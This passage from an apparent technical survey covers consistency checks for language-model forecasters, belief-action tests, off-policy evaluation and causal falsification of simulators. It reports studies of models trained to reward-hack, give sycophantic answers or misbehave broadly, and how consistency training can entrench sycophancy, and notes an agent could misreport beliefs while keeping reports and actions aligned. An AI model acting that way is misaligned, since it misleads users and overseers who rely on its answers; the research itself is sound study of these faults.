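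Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability 0.6 and its negation probability 0.5. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if that outcome occurs. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor pays 1 and keeps 0.1 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

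Paleka and colleagues' version assumes that prices move as the bettor trades. In the example, the bettor trades until the prices reach 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. If the forecaster's original probabilities are p for the event and q for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation give a profit of about 0.01, which was chosen as the threshold for failing a check. The formula treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious, since treating an 11% chance as 1% is a much bigger mistake than treating a 50% chance as 40%. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057. At that threshold, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional checks on questions from prediction websites.

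Checking rules one at a time can miss contradictions that appear only when several answers are combined. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 covers all of these contradictions. It states that a bettor can't guarantee a profit by betting at odds set by a group of probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply the theorem directly. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a share's return the next day falling in a certain range, with each question in a separate session. They then used a computer to search every combination of bets for the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Betting a third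 of a unit at each of the three probabilities guarantees a profit of 0.011.

This profit also equals the smallest change that would make the answers consistent. To make 0.6 and 0.5 consistent, for instance, at least one of them has to change by 0.05 or more, and splitting the stake between the two tickets guarantees a profit of 0.05 per unit. On average, GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models, needed a change of 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent, needed 20.

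Very little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency was random, since 95% of its answers were identical each time Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the inconsistency worse, and the most harmful ones raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. When the model answered all 14 questions together, the inconsistency almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models are mostly consistent within one conversation but often break the rules of probability across separate ones. Separate sessions are therefore a harder test, because the model doesn't have its other answers available and can't adjust the next one to match.

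### How well inconsistency tracks error

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its later error, measured by the average squared error, also called the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Correlation, prediction websites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
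| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, while the negation check gave a result in the wrong direction on one of them. One possible reason is that a forecaster with no knowledge can easily pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because it gives 0.5 as the probability that two events both happen, when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

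Some of the correlation comes from more capable models doing better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check was clearly more informative than the exam, but Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters.

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and error across their 15 models. But consistency predicted the size of the error much less well. The models' guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the relevant share prices in training, which would have improved their accuracy scores.

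### A consistent forecaster that is wrong

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day, in a town where it rains on 20% of days. If the model also gives 90% when the question is reworded, and 81% for rain on two days in a row, its answers all fit a single probability distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, no combination of bets at these odds can then guarantee a profit, so the model passes every static check built from these questions.

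It fails the prediction check almost at once. The KL divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 per day,

so the evidence against the model typically passes 20 to 1 within three days. Its Brier score is 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster that always says 50%.

For the same reason, making a forecaster consistent may barely improve its accuracy. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. This small improvement is certain only for the pair, since the forecast that the event will happen becomes less accurate if it does happen.

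Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects itself by generating related questions and replacing its answer with the one that a bettor's trades would produce. This made it more consistent on the rules they used for the correction, but didn't reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

### Consistency as a training target

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, nevertheless argue that developers should train models to be consistent. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so a model may learn to tell a user who thinks the flavouring MSG is safe that it is safe, and to warn a user who thinks it is harmful against eating too much. Either answer might look acceptable alone, and the inconsistency shows only when someone compares them.

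They propose scoring groups of answers and penalizing groups that break a rule that should connect the answers. Nobody has to supply the right answer, and judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a good one. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy such a rule by answering too cautiously to contradict itself, so they suggest combining the penalty with ordinary training for helpfulness. They leave open how much requiring more consistency would harm performance on tasks that call for flexibility.

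In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a different danger, that training a model to agree with itself may strengthen bad behaviour that is already consistent. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven methods of consistency training. In one method, the model writes three answers and is trained on the one to which it gives the highest probability. In another, it answers a question without any hint of the user's opinion, then is trained to give the same answer when the opinion is present.

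Each of the 602 runs compared how often a model misbehaved before and after consistency training:

| Fault | Example | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects | 72% |
| Reward hacking | The model writes code that works only on the test cases | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | The model rates a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambience | 50% |
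| Sycophancy | The model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 25% |

In three quarters of the runs, sycophancy did not improve and usually got worse. Agreement between answers favours recurring behaviour, and Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persisted because it is such a stable habit. The sycophantic models' answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

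As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each question, without selecting for consistency. Reward hacking still became less common in 70% of runs, so much of that benefit came from retraining on ordinary questions and answers. Average sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points, but it rose by 7.8 points when models revised their own drafts and trained on the revisions. Selecting or refining answers therefore seems to have increased sycophancy.

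A model's behavior before training also matters. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy by training models to ignore the user's opinion, but their models usually gave honest answers when no opinion was present. Africa and Mani's models were often already sycophantic, so they learned to repeat a bad answer. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and hardly changed in those that had. The study used artificial faults and didn't include models that scheme against their developers.

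Training a model on its own answers in effect counts them as evidence, a mistake that EvoBelief's strict accounting avoids. Without such a safeguard or an outside source of truth, consistency training can cause a model to consistently make an error it used to make only occasionally.

### Whether models act on the beliefs they state

A model's probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still have no effect on how it acts. Several recent studies come closer to an action test by comparing a model's statements with its choices.

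Early results were discouraging. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' stated confidence with their behaviour in interactive tasks, including whether they bet in line with their beliefs, and concluded that the two don't align. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studied models that could decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining scores zero. A model that is 60% confident should decline, because answering would lose 3 points on average. The models' stated confidence often helped predict whether they were right, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalties were high.

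These tests assume that the model's goal is to score points. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided assuming anything about its goals. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease in one session and a diagnosis in another. Suppose a model states a 30% probability for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the disease, the disease would be equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If it is more common among the 40, the diagnoses drew on information that the stated probability left out.

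All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset showed signs of such missing information, but the amount varied. Predicting the disease from both the model's diagnosis and its stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one.

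The models that did well on these tests weren't always the ones whose probabilities were most consistent with each other. Consistency among beliefs and consistency between beliefs and choices are therefore separate properties, and a tester has to check both. A model that passes both may still be misreporting its beliefs, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated agent could choose its reports and its actions to match.

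Newer models do better on consistency checks. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case in three sets of 500. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers, and used it to predict its other answers.

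For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. A single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable, and the wording of a choice affected them more. A bet that wins 2 if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above one third. Testing for the disease is worthwhile above the same probability if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for taking the bet than for ordering the test, while the strongest models had almost the same threshold for both.

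These were single decisions, and the evidence from longer tasks is mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models' stated beliefs correlated well with the experiments they chose. The paper also checked whether those beliefs changed consistently over time. A rational agent can't predict which way its belief will move next, because if it expected its estimate to rise, it would raise the estimate now. The models' beliefs moved most when the first data arrived, and later changes were closer to this standard. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates drifted further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), as agents reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds, changes in a particular belief didn't consistently explain changes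 in the preferred action.

A model's choices can agree with its beliefs even when both are wrong. For example, a model might forecast a 90% chance of rain every day and always recommend an umbrella. If it rarely rained, the advice would still match the forecast, but both would be wrong.

### What each test needs and misses

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | False models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
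| Static consistency check | Several questions whose true answers must fit together | Contradictions, including those about distant events and untried actions | Any whose answers all fit one probability distribution |
| Comparison of beliefs and choices | Stated probabilities and decisions about the same cases, and sometimes the true outcomes | Stated beliefs that leave out information or don't guide decisions | Any that the agent both states and acts on |
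| Action test | The ability to act, observe the outcome and refit the model | Wrong predictions for the recommended action, and advice that its own data overturn | Self-confirming models |

Bad luck can make a true model fail the prediction check but not a static check, because true probabilities never contradict one another. False alarms in a static check come from the questions. A paraphrase may accidentally describe a different event, and Fluri and colleagues warn that two different forecasts can both be right when a forecast influences its own outcome.

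Static checks can also find errors in answers to questions that no action will settle soon. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share returns on a single day ten years away. Some of its answers must be wrong, because they allowed a guaranteed profit that averaged 0.0077 per unit, nearly four times the figure for the next day.

The two tests can work together. Suppose the driver's planner is a language model. The driver asks for directions and gets the answer that Quarry Lane stops at the water. A neighbour asks about buses and gets an 80% chance that the number 12 crosses the river at the end of Quarry Lane. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it gives the driver a reason to try the lane. If the planner instead takes every answer from the same faulty map, the neighbour will also hear that no bus crosses there, and only a trip down the lane will reveal the bridge.

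## Counterfactual evaluation and the falsification of causal models

If someone else has already driven down Quarry Lane and kept records, the planner could learn about the bridge without sending anyone to look. Off-policy evaluation similarly uses data logged under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Taufiq explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2024) that this appeals to doctors because a randomised trial of a new treatment can be slow, expensive or unethical.

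### Reweighting the log

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients. Its doctors gave a drug to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones:

| Illness | Got the drug | Of these, survived | Didn't get it | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |

Treated patients did better than untreated ones in both groups. In total, however, 58 of the 100 treated patients survived, compared with 70 of the 100 untreated ones. The drug looks harmful in these totals only because the doctors mostly treated the sickest patients.

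The importance-weighted estimate corrects for this by giving each record a weight:

weight = probability of the logged action under the new rule ÷ its probability under the old rule

The estimate is the sum of weight × outcome, divided by the number of records. If the new rule is to treat everyone, a severely ill patient who got the drug has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, a mildly ill one has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and untreated patients have a weight of zero. Estimated survival is (1.25 × 40 + 5 × 18)/200 = 70%. The same calculation for treating no one gives 55%. The drug therefore raises survival by 15 percentage points, although in the raw totals survival is 12 points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

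The hospital can check a world model against this estimate without changing any patient's treatment. For example, if a simulator predicts 90% survival with everyone treated, its prediction conflicts with the estimate of 70%.

The estimate becomes noisy when the old rule rarely did what the new one would do. Suppose the old rule took an action in 1% of cases, and the action works half the time. In 1,000 records, about ten cases carry a weight of 100 each, and the standard error is 22 percentage points. A direct trial with 1,000 cases would have a standard error of 1.6 points. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes clipping, a common remedy that caps the weights. A cap of 50 halves the standard error in this example, but it also halves the average estimate, from 50% to 25%. Taufiq instead weights each record by how much more or less common its outcome would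 be under the new rule, which reduces the noise without adding bias.

Long plans make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If the new rule makes ten choices in a row, and the old rule would have made each of them half the time, only about one record in a thousand follows the new rule throughout, and each such record gets a weight of 1,024.

### Missing actions and hidden causes

Off-policy evaluation works only if, in each situation, the old rule sometimes took each action the new rule would take. If the doctors had never given the drug to mildly ill patients, the records couldn't show what it does for them. The action test has the same limit, since it provides no evidence about actions that nobody tried.

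This problem doesn't show up in the formula's output. Suppose the driver's log contains 1,000 trips over Station Bridge and none down Quarry Lane. For the rule "always take Quarry Lane", every logged trip has a weight of zero, so the estimated travel time is zero minutes. Such an estimate also has zero variance, so it looks perfectly precise (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026).

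A planner that always takes the action its model ranks highest produces a deterministic log. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that importance weighting can't evaluate actions outside such a log. An analyst could use a model's predictions to fill in the missing outcomes, but that would be circular if the purpose is to test that model. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other settings where someone did take the action. Records from another hospital may well show what a drug does, but this approach can't establish local facts, such as whether Quarry Lane has a bridge.

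The method also requires that there be no hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose the hospital's records leave out how ill each patient was. The hospital can then tell only that half of all patients got the drug, so every weight is 2. Estimated survival is 2 × 58/200 = 58% if everyone is treated and 2 × 70/200 = 70% if no one is. Based on these estimates, the hospital would withdraw a drug that saves lives, and more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

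Records from several hospitals can sometimes expose a hidden confounder. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, assume that differences between hospitals in how readily they treat patients are independent of differences in how their patients respond. If one hospital has sicker patients and the records don't show it, that hospital will appear both to treat more readily and to get worse results. The test looks for this kind of link across hospitals. A link may come from a hidden confounder or from a failure of one of the test's other assumptions, and the test can't distinguish between them.

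### Targeted trials for the gaps

When the log lacks an action, somebody has to take it. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that a proposed rule would often meet but the log rarely covers. More data from the old rule can't fill a gap in places the old rule never goes. They therefore add a limited number of test runs and choose them to minimise

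mismatch = sum over actions and situations of (share under the proposed rule)² ÷ (share in the combined data).

Suppose a proposed rule would use Station Bridge on half of all mornings and Quarry Lane on the other half. If the log contains only Station Bridge trips, the mismatch is infinite. Adding 100 test trips down Quarry Lane to 900 logged trips lowers it to 2.8, and adding 300 lowers it to 1.3. The mismatch reaches its minimum of 1 when the data match the proposed rule exactly. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimate's squared error that is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs.

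The test runs also have to obey the rules of the environment. For example, a test car can't start in the middle of a skid and has to drive into one. Nobody knows those rules exactly at the start, so the method runs tests in batches and replans after each one. In two simulated environments and a driving study with real traffic logs from Waymo, it gave more accurate estimates than other ways of collecting data.

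These trials are actions, but the proposed rule determines where they take place. If that rule also avoids Quarry Lane, the method gives no reason to send anyone there.

### Familiar tasks with changed assumptions

In language model research, "counterfactual evaluation" has a different meaning. Researchers change one assumption in a familiar task to test whether a model applies the rule it was given or recalls the usual answer. For example, they might ask it to add 35 and 46 in base nine, where the answer is 82 instead of 81. The test needs no log because the correct answer follows from the changed assumption.

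Open-ended counterfactual questions are still hard for models. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions about the consequences of changes to history, technology or nature. GPT-5.4 graded the answers on whether they stated and supported each causal step, kept to the premise and covered the important mechanisms. The grading of causal steps did not check whether the steps were true. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%, and the lowest score was 52.0%. One recurring fault was premise drift, in which an answer reverts to real-world assumptions.

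*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models with questions about computer programs, so each question has a definite answer. Suppose a program that adds a secret number to its input printed 10 when the input was 3. To work out what it would have printed for an input of 5, a model must first infer that the secret number is 7, then answer 12. Models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a changed input when they didn't have to infer anything hidden, but got fewer than half of the questions right when they did. Image generators have a similar weakness. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), most of them scored poorly when the prompt changed a physical rule, for example by making gravity pull sideways.

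*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes the difficulty models have with counterfactuals to training data, which record what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. A model that overcame this difficulty would show only that it can reason from an assumption, which may be false. A planner told to assume that Quarry Lane stops at the water would be marked correct for sending the driver to Station Bridge, whether or not the lane really stops there.

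### Why records can't certify a simulator

A digital twin is a simulator used as a world model of a particular real process, such as a patient's body or a make of car. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) defines a twin as correct if, for every sequence of actions and every starting condition, its simulated outcomes have the same probabilities as the real ones.

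Ordinary patient records, however many there are, cannot establish that a digital twin is correct without further assumptions. If some patients didn't receive a treatment, they might have survived with it or they might have died. The records would be identical in both cases because nobody saw either outcome, but a twin can be correct in only one of them. Certification becomes possible if the data contain no hidden confounders, as when treatment is assigned by coin toss, but records of ordinary care rarely meet that standard.

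Comparing a twin directly with the records can favour a false twin over a true one. In an example from Cornish and colleagues, drivers know whether their brake pads are old, but the data don't include this. Drivers with old pads avoid braking hard because the car might skid. Suppose half of all cars have old pads, and hard braking works 95% of the time with new pads and 45% of the time with old ones. Nearly all the hard braking in the data comes from cars with new pads, so it appears to work about 95% of the time. A twin that ignores old pads therefore matches the data better than a correct twin, which predicts 70% for the whole fleet.

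### Bounds that can refute a simulator

Records can still refute a twin, because they limit what could be true. Suppose 40% of patients received a treatment and 70% of those treated survived. These survivors are 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of all patients, and they would still have survived if everyone had been treated. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60% would have survived with treatment, so the survival rate with everyone treated lies between 0.28 and 0.88. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

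A simulator that predicts survival of 0.92 is therefore wrong, whatever hidden confounders the records contain. One that predicts 0.5 passes, though the true rate could easily be 0.8, which requires only that 87% of the untreated patients would have survived with the treatment. In that case, an analyst who assumed no hidden confounders would take the observed 70% as the true rate and reject a simulator that correctly predicted 0.8. The bounds avoid that mistake, but many wrong simulators also satisfy them.

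The distance between the bounds equals the share of patients who didn't get the treatment, here 0.6. If nobody got the treatment, the bounds are 0 and 1, so no prediction can fall outside them.

This is a serious limitation for treatments that last several hours, because few patients receive exactly the same sequence of doses. Cornish and colleagues address it by grouping patients by how their condition develops. If only 10% of all patients go four hours without extra fluids, the bounds for that sequence cover 90% of the possible range. But doctors may withhold extra fluids much more often when a patient's blood pressure stays normal. Among patients whose pressure stays normal until they either receive extra fluids or reach four hours, suppose 80% reach four hours without any. The bounds for that group then cover only 20% of the range. Cornish and colleagues proved that nobody can narrow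 these bounds without adding assumptions.

Their test uses the bounds as follows:

1. Set aside a small part of the records and use it to choose what to test. Each hypothesis concerns one outcome, such as heart rate, after one sequence of treatments in one group of patients.
2. Start the twin from the initial conditions of real patients, apply the same treatments, and average the simulated outcome.
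3. Calculate the bounds from the rest of the records.
4. Put a margin of error around the twin's average and around each bound. Reject the twin's prediction if it lies outside the bounds even after allowing for both margins.
5. Tighten the standard for rejection to allow for the number of hypotheses.

The test's margins are valid for any sample size, but they are wide. The test would need about 4,600 real patients and as many simulated ones to reject the prediction of 0.92 against the upper bound of 0.88 at the 5% level.

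### A test on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared its output with the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 583 records to choose hypotheses and the rest to test them. Each record covered four hours, and the treatment in each hour fell into one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They ran Pulse 26,115 times and tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities.

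They found errors in 10 of the 14. These are the results for the four quantities with the most rejections:

| Quantity | Rejections with the new bounds | Rejections with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

Grouping patients by how their condition developed helped greatly with chloride and potassium, but for skin temperature the simpler bounds rejected a larger share of hypotheses. Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose, so its developers know what to look for.

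Comparing averages alone would have been misleading. In one of two cases involving bicarbonate, which keeps the blood from becoming too acidic, Pulse's average was close to the average in the records, yet the test rejected Pulse at the first hour. In the other case, the averages were further apart, but the test didn't reject Pulse at any hour. The result depends on whether hidden confounding could explain the difference, and confounding can explain less of a difference when more of the group receives the treatment.

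Passing this test is weak evidence for the rest of Pulse's predictions. The bounds require a limited range, so Cornish and colleagues capped each quantity at roughly its 20th and 80th percentiles. As a result, the test can't detect an error confined to extreme values. The test also assumes that future patients will respond as past ones did. Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the patient groups ad hoc, and a different choice might expose other errors.

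### Whether causal graphs can all hold

The sepsis test treats the simulator as a black box. Other methods test causal claims, usually expressed as a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer these graphs from records alone, but the true graph is rarely available to check their results against.

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024) run the same causal discovery algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and check whether the resulting graphs can all be true. Suppose an algorithm is given data on exercise, sleep and age, and concludes that exercise improves sleep. Given data on exercise, sleep and working hours, it concludes that good sleep leads people to exercise. If causes never run in a loop, as the algorithm assumes, at least one of these conclusions is wrong. Rerunning the algorithm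 on different groups of people might never reveal the problem, because the contradiction can persist even with unlimited data.

The researchers proved that an algorithm's graphs will be compatible if its assumptions hold and it has enough data. A contradiction therefore shows that an assumption failed or that there was too little data. This is evidence against the algorithm rather than any particular graph, since the algorithm may still have found the true graph when it used all the variables.

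Researchers tested the idea on 100 simulated datasets that met the assumptions of an algorithm called RCD, but many of the graphs it produced still contradicted one another. Their score measures how often the graphs disagree about the effect of one variable on another, among the effects that at least one graph specifies. Datasets with worse scores tended to have more wrong links in the full graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of links in the true graph. When the researchers used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they got the more accurate graph for 68% of the datasets, a tie for 4% and the less accurate one for 28%.

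On a real dataset about signals inside cells, every algorithm tested did poorly. The score was medium to bad in two of the four cases, and the graphs in the other two were the most accurate. This fits the simulations, but four cases are too few to show much.

Faller and colleagues also describe an algorithm that always passes their test. It puts the variables in a fixed order, draws an arrow from each to all the later ones, and adds a possible hidden cause for every pair. Its graphs never conflict because they leave the size of every effect open, just as a forecaster who always answers 50% never fails a negation check. The researchers accept that their method can only falsify. A good score does not guarantee a good graph, and they have no rule for how good a score has to be.

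### Pairwise claims and abnormal events

People and language models usually make causal claims about two things at a time. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) tests whether such claims are compatible with one another. In one example, A, B and C each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a model claims that each unit of A raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.5, and that each unit of B raises C by 0.5. Each claim alone explains the whole correlation for its pair.

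Together, the claims predict too strong a correlation between B and C. Of A's total effect of 0.5 on C, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 passes through B, which leaves a direct effect of 0.25. Because A influences both B and C, it adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to their correlation. Adding B's own effect of 0.5 gives 0.625, but the observed correlation is 0.5. The claims can all be true only if some hidden cause happens to lower the correlation by exactly 0.125. The score is negative when the combined model needs more such hidden causes than the separate claims do, which counts as evidence against the claims.

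Jahn and Janzing asked several language models about seven variables, including literacy, income and life expectancy, and checked the answers against data from 179 countries. Many models scored below zero on average, although more capable ones tended to do better. But random claims scored above zero on average, so a positive score is no evidence that the claims are true. In a second version of the test, which ignored the size of effects, the only answer without a violation linked every variable to every other.

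An abnormal event can test a graph too. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph has a single arrow, from a database's delays to a website's delays. One day a fault starts in the database. Delays at least as long as the database's occur one day in 20, but delays at least as long as the website's occur one day in 10,000. If the graph were right, such a mild database delay would typically have at most a 20/10,000 = 0.2% chance of causing such an extreme website delay. The test therefore rejects the graph.

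A fault serves as an unplanned experiment, and a single one can be enough to test the causal model. The tester needs to know where the fault started, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have started. The method can detect a reversed arrow or a missing cause among the variables the fault affected, but it may miss errors elsewhere in the graph.

Orchard and colleagues tried their test on an online shop's computer system. Engineers often treat the map of which service calls which, with its arrows reversed, as a causal graph of such a system. When traffic was high, the test rejected this graph for almost every fault. An earlier test had found the same graph better than random, which is consistent with this result because a graph can be better than random and still be false. On measurements from a laboratory device whose causal structure is well understood, the new test rejected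 the graph no more often than expected by chance. A cruder check, which compared the graph with the output of a discovery algorithm, rejected it every time.

### Acting compared with analysing records

The sepsis study put no patient at risk. An action test of Pulse would have meant treating people with sepsis on the advice of a simulator that gets their blood chemistry wrong. The price of that safety is a longer list of assumptions or a weaker verdict:

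| Method | Cost and risk | What it assumes | False models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action test | Every round takes a real action, and bad advice does real harm | The agent can act on the advice and observe the outcome | Self-confirming models |
| Off-policy evaluation | Cheap and safe once a log exists | The log includes the new rule's actions, and no hidden cause affected both choices and outcomes | Models that are wrong only about actions missing from the log |
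| Causal bounds | Safe, but needs many records | Future cases will resemble past ones | Models whose predictions all lie within the bounds |
| Self-compatibility | Computing time only | One causal model produced all the data | Graphs with consistent errors, or with no testable claims |
| Outlier test | Needs normal records and one abnormal event | The tester knows where the fault began, or in how many places it could have begun | Graphs whose errors lie where the fault didn't reach |

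If a hospital follows a simulator's advice with every patient, the upper and lower causal bounds for the recommended treatment become equal, so hidden confounders cannot explain a wrong prediction as they might in existing records. The bounds for every other treatment widen to the full range.

An experimenter can avoid this by choosing actions for what they would reveal rather than their predicted payoff. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) gives the example of a causal diagram in which extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once their course load is held fixed. To test the diagram, the experimenter gives students more caffeine, keeps their course load the same, and checks whether their grades change.

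### Causal models that agree on all the data

Some false models can't be ruled out from the records because they make the same predictions as the true model for everything recorded. Suppose a town has more police patrols at Station Bridge on mornings with more jams. The patrols may cause the jams by slowing the traffic, or the jams may bring the patrols. If the two numbers vary in a simple enough way, both causal graphs fit the records equally well, however many mornings the records cover. The same problem can arise with three variables. The first may cause the second, which causes the third, or the chain may run in reverse, or the second may cause both of the others. All three graphs imply that the first and third variables are independent once the second is known. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that graphs equivalent in this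 sense imply the same independence statements, so tests of independence can't separate them.

A town can test whether patrols cause traffic jams or jams bring the patrols by withdrawing the patrols on randomly chosen mornings. If the jams continue, the patrols weren't causing them. But a planner whose model already assumes that the jams bring the patrols has no reason to recommend the experiment.

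Experiments can't always distinguish between causal models that disagree about individuals. Suppose half of all patients survive a disease with a drug and half survive without it. In one model, the drug does nothing. In another, it saves half of all patients and kills the other half. Both models predict 50% survival in every possible trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that experiments can refute a causal graph if someone can randomise the causes, but generally can't refute claims about what would have happened in an individual case. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, proposes five levels of checks for simulators that make such claims, and accepts that the counterfactual outcome remains unobserved at every level.

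If a hospital must give the drug to everyone or to no one, believing the wrong model does no harm, because survival is 50% either way. But a court deciding whether the drug killed a particular patient would need to know which model is true.
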